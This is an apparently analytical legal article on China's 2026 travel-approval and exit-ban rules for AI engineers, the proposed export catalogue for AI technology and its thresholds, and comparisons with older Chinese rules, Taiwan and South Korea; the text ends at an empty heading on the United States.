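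Article 2 lets officials warn and dissuade travellers but not stop them, contrary to World Journal's further warning that they could stop a trip by calling the destination risky. In the September statement, as reported in HK01's *中國9月15日出入境新規引關注 官方澄清非閉關鎖國* ("China's new exit and entry rules draw attention; officials clarify the country is not closing"), officials promised written reasons and a chance to appeal when they advise against a trip. Article 2 contains neither promise. An officer could still press a nervous traveller until she gives up the trip, which is harder to challenge than a formal refusal.

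UDN also reported the criticism that officials had long used opaque border controls and could now present them as lawful enforcement. The fifth point of Article 12 weakens the claim that such bans had no legal basis before, but a specific ground can make a power easier to use. Article 4 mentions technology directly and names the ministry that runs export controls, so a ministry official no longer has to argue that a leaked chip design is a matter of national security in general. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) describes the order, together with the outbound-investment rules, as an express legal basis for restricting travel in technology-export cases.

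So the technology ground adds little to what the central government could already do if it was determined to keep an engineer in China. It probably matters more in routine cases, where an exit ban is now one of the Commerce Ministry's standard responses to an export violation.

### Written notice and its exception

Under Article 6, the authority that decides on an exit ban must promptly tell the immigration authorities to enforce it. It must also inform the person banned, in writing, of the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and how to challenge the decision. This is an improvement for travellers, because Article 65 of the 2013 law requires the authority to notify border officers but does not mention informing the person banned.

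The officials who explained the regulation in July presented written notice as a protection of travellers' rights. They did not mention that the same article exempts the authority from informing the person if doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. The list again ends with *deng*, so other similar matters may qualify.

How often officials can withhold notice depends on how the exception is read. In Sinocism's translation, it applies where informing the person could cause harm. Song and Guan's translation is broader and excepts any matter involving national security or a criminal investigation. For example, an engineer whom the Commerce Ministry has already questioned about a leaked file would learn little from being told about the ban, so under Sinocism's version he should get notice. Under Song and Guan's version he might not, because his case concerns technological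 security, which Chinese officials generally treat as part of national security. The Chinese sentence leaves its subject unstated and allows either reading.

Article 6 also sets no deadline for informing the person. Song and Guan write that notice must come before a ban is imposed, but the article contains no such requirement. The authority could tell border officers about a ban days before it notifies the person.

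Either gap could lead to the situation World Journal describes, in which the traveller learns of the ban at the airport. Border officers must then inform him, but only in line with what the deciding authority has told them. If that authority has withheld the reasons, the officers may be able to tell him only that he cannot board.

### How a banned person can object

Article 6 requires officials to tell people which channels they can use to seek remedies, but it does not name those channels. A professor at the police university, quoted in the Shanghai government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026), praised the regulation for making the channels clearer. The 2013 law's clause on appeals applies to foreigners and other people from outside the mainland, and it covers measures such as detention for investigation and removal from China. A Chinese citizen therefore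 has to use the general laws.

These offer two routes. In administrative reconsideration, a government body reviews the decision. The person usually has 60 days to apply after learning of the decision. When a State Council department made the decision, the same department reviews it, so an engineer banned by the Commerce Ministry would have to apply to that ministry. If the ministry upholds the ban, the engineer may sue or ask the State Council for a final ruling.

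He can also go straight to court, normally within six months of learning of the ban. In an administrative lawsuit the government body has to prove that its decision was lawful, which should help someone who denies breaking any export rule. The 2013 law makes a few kinds of decision final, including deportations and refusals to extend a foreigner's visa, but not exit bans on citizens. The ministry might still argue that the ban is an act of state, like a decision on defence or foreign affairs, which courts do not review. That argument looks weak for an ordinary export violation and stronger for a ban based on national security.

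A person who has not been notified legally has the same rights. The 60-day and six-month periods start only when he learns of the decision, although he generally cannot sue more than five years after it was made. The practical difficulty is that he may not know which department banned him, on which ground or for what conduct.

He would first have to ask the officers at the airport which authority made the decision, and keep any paper they give him. If they do not answer, he could write to the National Immigration Administration and the Commerce Ministry, or bring a complaint against the border station that stopped him. The station would probably reply that it was carrying out another authority's decision, which might at least reveal which authority that was. But if the reasons are secret, he has to argue against a case he has not seen, and the department may ask the court to keep its evidence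 confidential. The right to sue helps him much less than it helps someone who has a written decision.

Song and Guan advise people who receive a decision to check who made it, the facts and legal grounds, how long it lasts and which remedies it lists. In a technology case, it makes sense to check the legal ground first. If the decision cites the technology ground of Article 4, the engineer can dispute that he committed a breach. If it cites the fifth point of Article 12, there may be no breach to dispute, and he has to argue that he is not a danger.

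### Three travellers

A DeepSeek researcher on the approval list who has broken no rule, for example, has to ask for approval to travel to a conference in Vienna and present a published paper. The technology ground of Order 841 does not apply to her, however.

Article 3 applies to the engineer, as it does to every traveller. She has to give her real reason for the trip and may have to show the conference invitation. This could matter if officials refuse her request and she goes to the airport anyway. If she tells the officer that she is going on holiday, he can stop her for the false statement, in effect using Order 841 to enforce the unpublished list. If she tells the truth, he needs another basis for stopping her, such as a ministry's ban under the fifth point of Article 12.

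Order 841 would have the same result if the conference were in Hong Kong. The 2013 law counts trips from the mainland to Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as leaving the country, so exit bans and border checks apply to those trips too. It is unclear whether the approval requirement also covers them.

The second traveller, an engineer, is not on the list. Before leaving his job in Hangzhou, he uploaded source code to the server of his next employer, a company in Singapore, without the required export licence. He needs no approval for his flight, but the Commerce Ministry can ban him if it finds that this breach may endanger industrial or technological security.

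If the police have opened a criminal case against him, the ministry does not need to act, because Article 12 already bars criminal suspects from leaving. Officials can withhold notice to protect the investigation. If he had flown to Singapore before anyone noticed the upload, an exit ban would affect him only if he returned to China and then tried to leave again.

Being on the list would change little for an engineer. He would also have to ask for approval, but approval would not protect him from a ban. Song and Guan make this point about public officials, whose employers may approve a trip that another authority then lawfully stops. There is no reason to expect engineers to be treated differently.

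The third traveller teaches music at a school in Beijing and wants to visit his sister in Sydney. His wife runs an AI company and is on the approval list. If officials have extended the requirement to her family, he needs approval. Otherwise, he can probably travel without it.

Order 841 gives officials no ground to ban him because of his marriage. Article 4 covers only the traveller's own conduct, so even an export violation by his wife would not be enough to ban him. Song and Guan similarly write that, in principle, the ordinary rules still apply when relatives of public officials themselves apply for residence abroad. His position would change if he carried a drive containing her company's controlled code to Sydney, because he might then have broken an export rule himself.

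The fifth point of Article 12 is again the hardest to rule out. A ministry would have to decide that the teacher himself may endanger national security and interests. It might argue that a foreign government could use him to put pressure on his wife, or that she is more likely to stay abroad on her next trip if he is already there. The wording is loose enough for an official to try this, but doing so would stretch a rule about dangerous travellers to cover a man whose only connection with AI is his wife's job.

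## When does an engineer's knowledge count as a technology export?

China can impose an exit ban on technology grounds only on someone who has broken a trade rule. The rules most relevant to AI engineers are the technology import-export regulations, which cover all civilian technology, and the Export Control Law, which covers items that matter to national security. They define an export differently, so the same conversation can count as an export under only one of them.

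### What counts as an export

The State Council's *Administrative Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Technology Import and Export* (2020) define a technology export as a transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. Article 2 lists patent sales and licensing, transfers of technical secrets, technical services, and transfers "by other means".

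This definition covers know-how, since a training method that a company keeps to itself is a technical secret. Teaching and advising people can count as technical services. Article 2 does not distinguish between an emailed file and a spoken explanation, so an engineer can export technology by explaining it in a meeting.

*全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规* (2025) ("Compliance for Chinese technology companies going abroad"), an article by lawyers on Mondaq, says that technicians in China who provide technical services to an overseas company in the same group are quite likely to be exporting technology under this definition, because the regulations make no exception for transfers within a group. An Alibaba engineer in Hangzhou who spends a week helping colleagues in Singapore by video call may therefore be exporting technology, even though no one outside the group learns anything.

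The definition covers only technology that leaves China, so explaining a method to a Canadian colleague in the Hangzhou office is probably not an export unless the colleague later takes the method home. The transfer also has to happen through trade, investment or cooperation. An engineer who tells his brother in Sydney about a failed training run over dinner isn't doing any of these in the ordinary sense, though an official might argue that the words "by other means" cover the conversation.

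Most technology exports are legal. Article 5 permits free import and export of technology unless a law or regulation provides otherwise, so an engineer's advice can count as an export and still be legal.

The Export Control Law covers fewer technologies but more ways of passing them on. Article 2 in China Daily's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) covers dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses), military and nuclear items, and other goods, technologies and services related to national security or to obligations such as non-proliferation. It also covers technical documents and data about these items. The law controls their transfer out of China, and it also applies whenever a Chinese citizen or organisation provides them to a foreign organisation or individual.

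Under this law, the conversation in the Hangzhou office can be an export. The law firm Pillsbury (2020) compared this part of the law to the US concept of a "deemed export" and warned that it could affect exchanges between Chinese and foreign employees of the same company. The law may also cover a Chinese citizen who passes on controlled technology while abroad. Canada's Trade Commissioner Service reads it that way in *Understanding China's Export Control Law*, which advises companies that the law applies wherever the transfer takes place.

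China's regulation on dual-use items counts some transfers as exports even when nothing is sold. In the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, exports include transfers through donation, exhibition, cooperation and assistance, so a free demonstration at a trade fair could qualify.

For most engineers who work on language models, the civilian regulations are more relevant than the Export Control Law, but that law is starting to cover some AI work. HK01's *商務部對腿式機械人實施出口管制 涉軍民兩用涵蓋7項關鍵指標* (2026) ("Commerce Ministry imposes export controls on legged robots") reported that the ministry announced dual-use controls on 30 November 2026, to take effect on 29 December. The controls cover software for collecting data and training models, and ten kinds of technology specific to legged robots, including how a robot perceives its surroundings and decides on tasks. From 29 December,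 an engineer in Shenzhen who explains her robot's task-planning method to a German colleague at the next desk may need a licence. The ministry exempted technology for controlling the robots' movements and operations when it is used for basic research, but HK01 mentions no such exemption for the other nine technologies.

### The export catalogue

The export catalogue lists the civilian technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. *Keeping value chains at home*, by the German think tank MERICS, calls China unique in running such a civilian system alongside its dual-use controls. The system is meant to protect innovation and industrial capacity at home, so the catalogue can include technologies with no military use.

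China drew up the catalogue in 2001 and has revised it several times. According to an article by lawyers on Mondaq, it contained 24 prohibited and 110 restricted technologies before a further revision in July 2025. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) explains that this revision added several technologies for making lithium-ion batteries.

Nobody may export a prohibited technology. A company that wants to export a restricted one must apply to its provincial commerce department before signing a contract. If that department and the science and technology authorities agree, the company receives a letter of intent, signs the contract and then applies for an export licence. For technology outside the catalogue, the company only has to register the contract on the Commerce Ministry's website after it takes effect.

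This procedure was designed for a company with a foreign customer and a contract. An engineer who answers a technical question in casual conversation has no contract to submit, and few would think to write to the provincial commerce department first.

China added AI to the catalogue in August 2020. The law firm Fieldfisher noted that the change came while Chinese-affiliated companies in the United States were fighting the Trump administration's bans. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, links the addition of algorithms to the threat to ban TikTok unless it sold its US assets.

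One entry restricts technology for recommending content to individual users. It covers methods for learning a person's preferences from large amounts of data, modelling the content and matching the two, as well as the large-scale computing systems that support recommendation algorithms. The lawyers writing on Mondaq said that, taken literally, this could include algorithms that a great many internet companies use. Yet they knew of only a few companies whose licence applications under the entry had been formally accepted.

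This gap between the wording and the practice puts individuals at risk. An engineer who once helped a foreign affiliate tune its video feed may have exported a restricted technology without a licence, when hardly anyone applied for one. She also cannot easily find out how officials would have classified her work. The lawyers wrote that the authorities had issued no detailed guidance on identifying restricted technologies and did not publish the results of licence applications. In their experience, officials judged each case separately, and the outcome might depend on a company's fame or market share as well as on the technology.

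### The draft of 16 October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biopharmaceuticals. The proposal would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* ("Revision of the technology export catalogue, part one").

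The ministries took comments until 15 November and do not appear to have published a final catalogue by 6 December, so the proposed prohibitions and licence requirements are not yet law. An engineer who advised a foreign company in November cannot have broken them, but she may have broken an older licensing rule.

The entry that matters most to the engineers behind Qwen or DeepSeek covers the core technology of large models. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, this includes model weights, key checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), source code, architecture design, and technology for improving training and speeding up the finished model.

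Weights and source code are files, so a company can search its servers for them and record who has downloaded them. But an experienced engineer can explain much of a model's architecture or training from memory, and the draft would put that knowledge under the same licence requirement. It is less clear whether the requirement would cover tacit knowledge. An engineer may have learned to recognise from a few odd readings that a training run is about to fail, but she might struggle to describe this skill on a form. The catalogue lists technologies, so officials would have to decide whether her skill is a technology or just part of being good at her job.

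Several other entries affect AI engineers. According to The Straits Times, the draft would restrict technology for designing AI chips made with 14-nanometre or more advanced processes, or with advanced 2.5D or 3D packaging. That could easily apply to Alibaba's chip designers. National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) also lists AI agents, computing clusters, tools for finding software vulnerabilities and some translation technology as restricted, all subject to thresholds or exclusions. The draft would prohibit exports of certain technology for generating malicious code, as well as models trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive category.

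### Which models pass the thresholds?

A large model's core technology would need a licence if the model met any one of three tests.

| Test | Threshold in the draft | Chinese models in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At least 10²⁶ operations | The largest runs used about 2×10²⁵ |
| Size | At least 2 trillion parameters | Four models pass |
| Ranking | Global top ten in public evaluations at the time of export | Depends on which rankings count |

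Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The research group Epoch AI, cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that the largest Chinese training runs reached a fifth of the threshold.

The number of parameters, or weights, in a model is a measure of its size. The four Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters are Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek's largest models had around a trillion parameters or more, but none exceeded 2 trillion.

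Many Chinese companies use a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only a small part of its network to process each token (a word or piece of a word). Such a model can be well over the size threshold but far below the compute threshold. If its name follows Alibaba's usual convention, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token:

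training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training the model takes about 570 billion operations per token, because 95 billion of its parameters are active. Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active, about 7 trillion tokens would be enough. The compute test therefore misses models that the size test covers. This matters in China because companies there have less computing power than their US rivals and have more reason to use designs that activate only some of the parameters.

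ChinaTalk points out that companies could try to avoid the size test by building models slightly below 2 trillion parameters. Alibaba seems unlikely to do so. According to The Straits Times, it announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, which would all exceed that threshold.

The ranking test is the hardest to apply because the draft does not name a ranking, and rankings often differ. The draft refers to public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in areas such as overall performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency and how often the model is used worldwide. ChinaTalk warns that a top-ten place in a single narrow category might be enough. A cheap, widely used model could qualify even if several others are more capable.

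For DeepSeek's engineers, this may be the most important test until the company releases a larger model. The ranking at the time of export is what counts, so explaining the same training method might require a licence in March but not in June, if newer models have pushed DeepSeek's out of the top ten by then. An engineer would have to check the rankings before a meeting without knowing which one officials use.

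The Straits Times described the draft differently, as applying to models that pass the size or ranking test and were also trained on "important data", the Chinese regulators' term for information that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. If a model had to meet both conditions, the rule would cover fewer models. But National Law Review and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat important data as a separate reason for needing a licence. There are exceptions for such data, for example when it makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the company meets further conditions, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal add that these do not exempt a model from the other tests. Their reading is more detailed and probably right, so a model with 2.4 trillion parameters would be covered whatever its training data.

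### Public and open-source technology

The draft excludes technology already public through open-source release, academic papers or similar routes. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson told reporters that this exclusion was meant to support international exchange and that companies would still be able to export the vast majority of AI technology freely (ITHome, 2026).

The exclusion applies only to what a company has published. Anyone could discuss a restricted model's published weights with foreigners, but sharing its unpublished training code with them would still require a licence. According to ChinaTalk, many Chinese companies keep their training code private.

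A model that a company is about to release also differs from one already released, because, as National Law Review points out, its technology is not yet public. The ministries propose automatic licences for open-source releases, and the spokesperson said these licences would generally be granted as soon as a company applied. A company that forgot to apply might still break the rule, even if officials would have approved the release the same day. Companies planning to release models above the thresholds have a reason to release them before the catalogue becomes final.

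It is less clear how officials would treat the first publication of a research paper. The spokesperson listed open-source release, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards among the cases for automatic licences, but mentioned papers only as a way in which technology has already become public. The list is open-ended, so officials could add papers to it. Until they do, a researcher who wants to present a new training method for a 2.4-trillion-parameter model cannot be sure which procedure to follow.

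A Chinese company would generally not need a technology-export licence to sell foreign customers access to a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface, because the customers receive the model's answers and not the model. It would need a licence to install the same model on a foreign customer's servers. Jincheng Tongda & Neal caution that a company offering online access could still export technology if it also gave the customer controlled technical documents. The same presumably applies if a support engineer helping a customer with the interface explains how the company trained the model.

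### Registration before the catalogue is final

The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Since 16 October 2026, exporters have had to register exports of the 40 listed technologies with the Commerce Ministry before completing them, including exports already under way. The requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision with such a requirement and thinks Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license.

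Registration is a filing and does not require approval, according to National Law Review. A company has to register when it:

- transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
- licenses technology in China for use abroad;
- comes under a foreign owner or controller, as Manus would have done;
- does anything else for which the Commerce Ministry specifically requires registration.

The company gives details such as the export's recipient, destination, purpose and expected value, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) ("Ministries plan to prohibit or restrict exports of 40 technologies"). The company has to judge for itself whether its technology is on the list.

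None of these situations clearly includes an engineer who gives advice in person. If her employer has licensed a training method to a foreign company, her advice may be part of that export. Informal advice without a licence agreement fits these situations less well. However, the registration form refers to exports without a contract. ChinaTalk suggests that this means open-source releases and code shared between companies in the same group, but the phrase could also apply to advice.

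Failing to register might be grounds for an exit ban. The Commerce Ministry based the duty to register on the Foreign Trade Law, so a failure to register could well count as a breach of the technology-trade rules that Article 4 of Order 841 refers to. The ministry would also have to find that the breach may endanger industrial or technological security. That would be hard to argue if a company filed its form a week late, but easier if someone had secretly transferred the weights of an unreleased model. In that case, the ministry could cite the missing registration as a breach before any licence requirement exists.

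### Sending people abroad

China's outbound-investment rules deal more directly with people. Order 837, the State Council's regulation on outbound investment, took effect on 1 July 2026. According to Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, Article 13 bars investors from exporting goods, technology, services or data whose export is prohibited, or using them in foreign investments. It requires permission to do either with items whose export is restricted.

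Article 13 also covers investors who transfer such technology by sending staff abroad or arranging cross-border guidance and training. Xie and colleagues see this as a response to companies that disguise exports of controlled technology. A company might, for example, leave its source code in Hangzhou and send the five engineers who wrote it to rebuild the system in Singapore.

The older regulations probably covered many of these cases already, because technical services can be exports. Article 13 makes it harder for a company to argue that it merely moved some employees. Whether the article applies depends on whether the technology is prohibited or restricted, so it is not a general ban on sending engineers abroad. A company with a licence to export a restricted technology can presumably send people to help the foreign recipient use it.

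The regulation applies to investors, and Reed Smith (2026) notes that these now include individuals living in China as well as companies. An engineer who invests her savings in a startup in Singapore and trains its staff in a restricted method could therefore breach Article 13 herself. If a foreign lab hires her instead, she has not made an outbound investment, so the relevant rules are the ordinary export rules.

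Penalties under Order 837 mostly concern the investment. If an investment is prohibited or lacks approval, for example, officials can order the investor to sell its foreign assets, fine it up to 10% of the amount invested and bar it from further outbound investment for one to three years. They can also fine the executives and others directly responsible up to 100,000 yuan each. For an engineer, an exit ban under Order 841 could be much more serious than that fine.

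Xie and colleagues advise AI companies to check whether their overseas teams can see model parameters or access research systems in China, and whether training for foreign clients might need permission. These checks should continue after the investment is complete, because a team in Singapore may start with published models and later ask its colleagues in China for help with an unreleased one.

Further rules on outbound investment from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, took effect on 1 December 2026, replacing a 2017 framework. Singh reports in *China tightens outbound investment rules to curb technology outflows* that investments in sensitive countries and industries need the agency's approval. Chinese investors must now report even non-sensitive investments made through foreign companies they control at least ten working days in advance, whatever the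 amount. Previously, this requirement applied only to investments of $300 million or more.

The lower limit could affect small research offices. Suppose a Chinese AI company's subsidiary in Singapore invests $3 million in a new laboratory in London. This is far below the old reporting limit, but officials now hear about the investment before it goes ahead. They could then ask which engineers will move there and what those engineers know.

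Singh writes that the rules also aim to keep critical technology and talent from moving abroad, citing the consultancy Eurasia Group via CNBC. That may well be one of the agency's aims, but the provisions she describes concern investments, and none requires an individual engineer to ask permission before traveling or taking a new job.

### One engineer, three acts

Suppose an engineer in Hangzhou, a Chinese citizen, has helped train a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Her company has published the weights and a paper about the model, but not its training code or the methods that made training stable. Over a year, she gives a talk at a conference abroad, advises a foreign partner company, and then takes a job at a foreign lab.

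Her talk covers only what is in the paper. It probably isn't a violation, either now or under the draft, because the results are already public. If she is on the approval list, she still needs permission for the trip.

Questions after a talk are riskier than the talk itself. An audience member may ask how the team fixed an unstable training run. If the paper does not explain this, the engineer's answer reveals a technical secret. It is unclear whether a two-minute answer at a conference counts as economic and technical cooperation, and no public case seems to settle the question. She can avoid the problem by discussing only what is in the paper, but researchers often go to conferences to hear what papers leave out.

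The advice to the foreign partner is the activity most likely to be a violation. She spends three days at its office explaining the unpublished training methods, which is a transfer of technical secrets, a technical service or both. She does this as part of a business relationship, so it fits the definition of a technology export well.

That does not yet make her advice illegal. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, training methods for large language models do not seem to need an export licence unless they fall under an older entry. Her company would normally have to register its contract with the partner. It may also have to make the interim registration, because the proposed entry covers technology for improving the training of models this large. If the ministries adopt the draft unchanged, the same three days of advice will require a licence because the model meets the size test,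 even if training it took only a fifth of 10²⁶ operations.

If the advice is part of a joint research project that uses the partner's computers abroad, the licence might be automatic, but someone still has to apply for it. The draft doesn't specify the details of the procedure, and a company that assumes its project qualifies could later find that officials disagree.

It is also uncertain who would have broken the rule. The exporter must obtain the licence, and here the exporter would normally be her employer. If her manager told her that the company had a licence and it did not, she could argue that the company committed the violation and that Article 4 gives the ministry no reason to ban her. The ministry might reply that she transferred the technology herself. Her position would be weaker if she had advised the partner privately, for a fee, without telling her company, because she would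 then probably be the exporter.

An engineer who accepts a job at a foreign lab does not in itself transfer technology, and none of the export rules described here prohibits a Chinese citizen from working for a foreign company. She could violate the rules if she takes source code with her or explains her old employer's unpublished methods to her new colleagues. It would be easier for the ministry to prove that she copied restricted code to a foreign server without a licence than that she explained those methods.

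Explaining the methods from memory is much harder to classify. If she does it on a video call from Hangzhou before she moves, the knowledge clearly goes from China to a foreign country, but if she does it after six months in London, the conversation takes place entirely outside China. The ministry could argue that the technology left the country with her, but then almost any engineer who emigrates might be exporting technology, even one who never shares it. It could also argue that the export took place when she spoke, but it would then have to explain how a conversation in London moved technology out of China.

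The Export Control Law would avoid this difficulty because it seems to cover what Chinese citizens provide to foreigners anywhere, but it would apply only if her methods were controlled items under that law. The October draft belongs to the civilian system. The spokesperson described the main test in that system as whether a restricted technology moves from inside China to outside.

Finally, her new job will draw on general skills she would have used at any employer. She might choose a better experiment because she remembers one that failed in Hangzhou, without describing the old one. Neither the technology import-export regulations nor the draft, as the ministry has explained it, distinguishes an engineer's experience from her former company's technology. An official who wanted to stop her from returning to London after a visit home could argue that she had exported the company's technology,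 and she would have little published guidance to help her show otherwise.

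## How does this compare with older Chinese rules and with rules elsewhere?

When officials began notifying AI engineers of the requirement in 2026, many other people in China already needed permission to go abroad. Most of them handled state secrets or worked for the state, and many of the rules that apply to them are public.

### People who handle state secrets

The closest precedent in Chinese law is the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), or State Secrets Law. It defines a state secret as a matter vital to national security and interests that only a limited number of people may know for a set period. An authority must identify the secret through a legal procedure. State secrets can concern science and technology as well as defence, diplomacy and the economy.

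People in posts that involve state secrets need approval to leave the country. Under Article 45 of the State Secrets Law, the authorities must refuse if they believe a trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. This clause is the same in the 2010 and 2024 versions of the law, according to a comparison by NPC Observer (2024), a website that follows China's legislature. The 2024 revision also restricts travel by people who have left such posts. For a period set by the employer, they may not go abroad in breach of the secrecy rules. The 2010 version limited only the jobs they could take. The revision also provides for compensation or other suitable treatment when secrecy duties restrict someone's rights.

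Under the State Council's implementing regulation, in force since September 2024, the employer's personnel department and secrecy office give an opinion on the travel request, and whoever has authority over the person's employment and foreign travel then decides. The traveller must take secrecy training before leaving and report on her time abroad.

People in these posts know that the rule applies to them because their employer must vet them first and they must sign a secrecy commitment. The restrictions can be severe. In 2019 the Chinese Academy of Surveying and Mapping, a state research institute, told staff that it would generally refuse private trips by people in the top category of secret-holders. Other staff it had registered with the police could normally take one private trip a year.

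China has also limited the travel of nuclear scientists for years, according to Bloomberg's May story in The Straits Times. Bloomberg did not name the legal basis, but it is probably the State Secrets Law, since much nuclear research is classified.

### Passports in the personnel office

Employers' custody of passports affects far more people and has a weaker legal basis. Zhejiang Normal University, in the same province as Alibaba and DeepSeek, issued its current rules in April 2026. The university's register with the local police includes managers, people in classified posts, members of government talent programmes and everyone with the rank of associate professor or above, even those who have never seen secret material.

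She has to hand her passport to the personnel office. To visit her sister in Sydney, she applies online in the ten days before the trip, or in the ten days before the holidays begin if she is going then. Her department, the university's discipline office and the personnel office check the request, and she gets her passport back only if they approve. Each trip needs separate approval. After the trip, she returns the passport and submits a screenshot of her official border record. If she resigns, the university has a month to take her off the register and return her passport.

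The university's rules rest on notices from the Communist Party and the police, not on a law requiring professors to surrender their passports. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's medical school, whose register includes the heads of classified research projects, cites 2003 provisional rules on private travel by state employees and a 2015 notice on improperly held travel documents. Someone who breaks the Zhejiang rules faces criticism or discipline at work, unless they have also committed a crime. Official trips follow a separate procedure. At Wuhan University, for example, the international office approves them under powers delegated by the Education Ministry and other authorities.

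Human Rights Watch (2025) found that employers had long held the passports of high-level officials and had begun holding those of lower-level staff at schools, universities and hospitals. The authorities say they want to prevent corruption and leaks of state secrets. Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) reports that state-company executives with access to confidential information have also long faced limits on private travel. In 2023, Reuters reported that civil servants and employees of state-linked companies faced tighter limits during a campaign against foreign influence.

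### Could the older rules cover a private AI company?

The State Secrets Law can apply to private companies. Its travel rule covers anyone in a classified post, although the South China Morning Post described it as covering state employees with access to confidential information. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* also counts companies with access to state secrets among those the revision mainly affects.

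A company that assembles a classified computer system for a ministry, for example, needs a security qualification, and the staff who do the work must normally be Chinese citizens. If Alibaba had such a contract, the text of the law implies that its engineers in classified posts would need approval for every foreign trip. It is not publicly known whether anyone on the approval list does such work.

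More speculatively, officials might also classify an AI company's own research. Central and provincial authorities can classify scientific secrets, and an unreleased training method might qualify, but weights that anyone can download could not sensibly be a state secret. The company would also have to vet the engineers, mark the files and keep them off ordinary internet-connected systems, which would be awkward for a business that sells its models around the world.

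Bloomberg's account of the approval list does not fit this procedure well. Its sources mentioned no vetting or signed commitments, and said officials choose people for their importance to the country. Article 45 also covers only the people who handle the secrets, so it cannot be the reason some spouses and children now need approval.

The passport rules seem even less suitable. Hangzhou Normal University registers staff who deal with "industry secrets", as many Qwen engineers would, but the 2003 rules behind this system concern state employees. Song and Guan, the Han Kun lawyers, write that whether someone is a public official depends mainly on the person's actual position and functions, not only on the type of employer. An engineer at a private company might therefore count as a public official if she performed public duties, but these would hardly include training a commercial language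 model.

Private employers also have a weak legal basis for holding passports. China's Passport Law forbids any organisation from illegally seizing a passport. DeepSeek's engineers may have handed theirs over voluntarily, although it is hard to say how voluntary this is when an employer asks.

The government may not be relying on any of these rules. The Exit and Entry Administration Law lets a ministry ban a person from leaving China on national-security grounds. Human Rights Watch says the Passport Law similarly lets the authorities refuse a passport to someone whose departure would harm national security. Neither provision requires people to ask before each trip, but an engineer who knows that officials could ban her from leaving has a good reason to ask when they tell her to. The approval requirement may work mainly through this threat, without a specific legal basis of its own.

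### Taiwan: one destination and publicly funded research

Taiwan has a published rule that requires people who work on government-funded core technologies to get approval for travel to mainland China. It took effect on 28 April 2023 (Taipei Times, 2023).

Taiwan's funding regulation applies only when the government provides more than half of a project's money and the expected or actual results fall under the cabinet's published list of core technologies. That list grew to 42 items in February 2026, according to Chambers' *Corporate M&A 2026* (2026). The rule does not cover an engineer at a Taiwanese chip company who works only on company-funded research, however valuable her knowledge is.

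When the cabinet changes the list, the funding agencies have three months to look for projects that might now qualify. A panel of at least five experts and officials examines these projects, and the project leader can attend to explain the work. The names of staff who know the technical secrets then go to the National Immigration Agency, which passes them on to airports and ports. The staff must also be told. The agency's standard letter, *Notice of Prohibiting Entry to the Mainland Area*, states that the law prohibits them from going to the mainland without approval.

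An engineer on this register has to apply seven working days before the trip, even if she is only changing planes in Shanghai. She needs an accepted reason, such as visiting close family, dealing with a relative's illness or death, or attending an exchange related to her work. In December 2025 the government narrowed the range of relatives who count. A committee that includes the interior and justice ministries and the National Security Bureau decides whether to approve the trip. If she goes without approval, she can be fined NT$2 million to NT$10 million, roughly US$60,000 to US$300,000. Under Article 9 of Taiwan's cross-strait law, she still needs approval for three years after she leaves the work or the funding ends. If the committee refuses, she can use Taiwan's general administrative appeal procedure and then go to court.

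She can fly to Tokyo or San Francisco without asking anyone, unless she also handles state secrets. A different Taiwanese law requires people who handle state secrets to get their agency's approval for any trip abroad, until three years after they stop handling them. Taiwan's Ministry of Justice applies this to everyone whose job lets them know, hold or use a secret, regardless of what they do with it. The rule is quite close to the one in China's State Secrets Law.

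Taiwan's cabinet approved a draft in December 2025 that would also require legislators to get approval for trips to the mainland, the Taipei Times (2025) reported.

### South Korea: technology transfers and job moves

South Korea's Industrial Technology Protection Act concentrates on the technology. The industry ministry publishes a list of national core technologies in fields such as chips, displays and shipbuilding. A company that developed one of these technologies with state research money needs the ministry's approval to export it, and other companies must report such exports in advance. Someone who leaks a national core technology for use abroad faces at least three years in prison and, since 2025, a fine of up to 6.5 billion won.

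A 2022 law on strategic industries deals more directly with people. A company can ask the government to designate key specialists, then sign contracts with them that limit moves to foreign competitors. If the company fears a leak, it can ask the government for a specialist's entry and exit records. Neither law requires a Samsung chip designer to get permission for a trip to Shanghai, although her employer may later find out about it.

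South Korea also has exit bans. Under its Immigration Act, the justice minister can bar criminal suspects from leaving, as well as certain other people whose departure might harm national interests, public safety or the economic order. The second ground is broad, much like its Chinese counterpart. A banned person can object to the minister within ten days of learning of the ban, and can also go to court.

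### The United States: clearances and deemed exports

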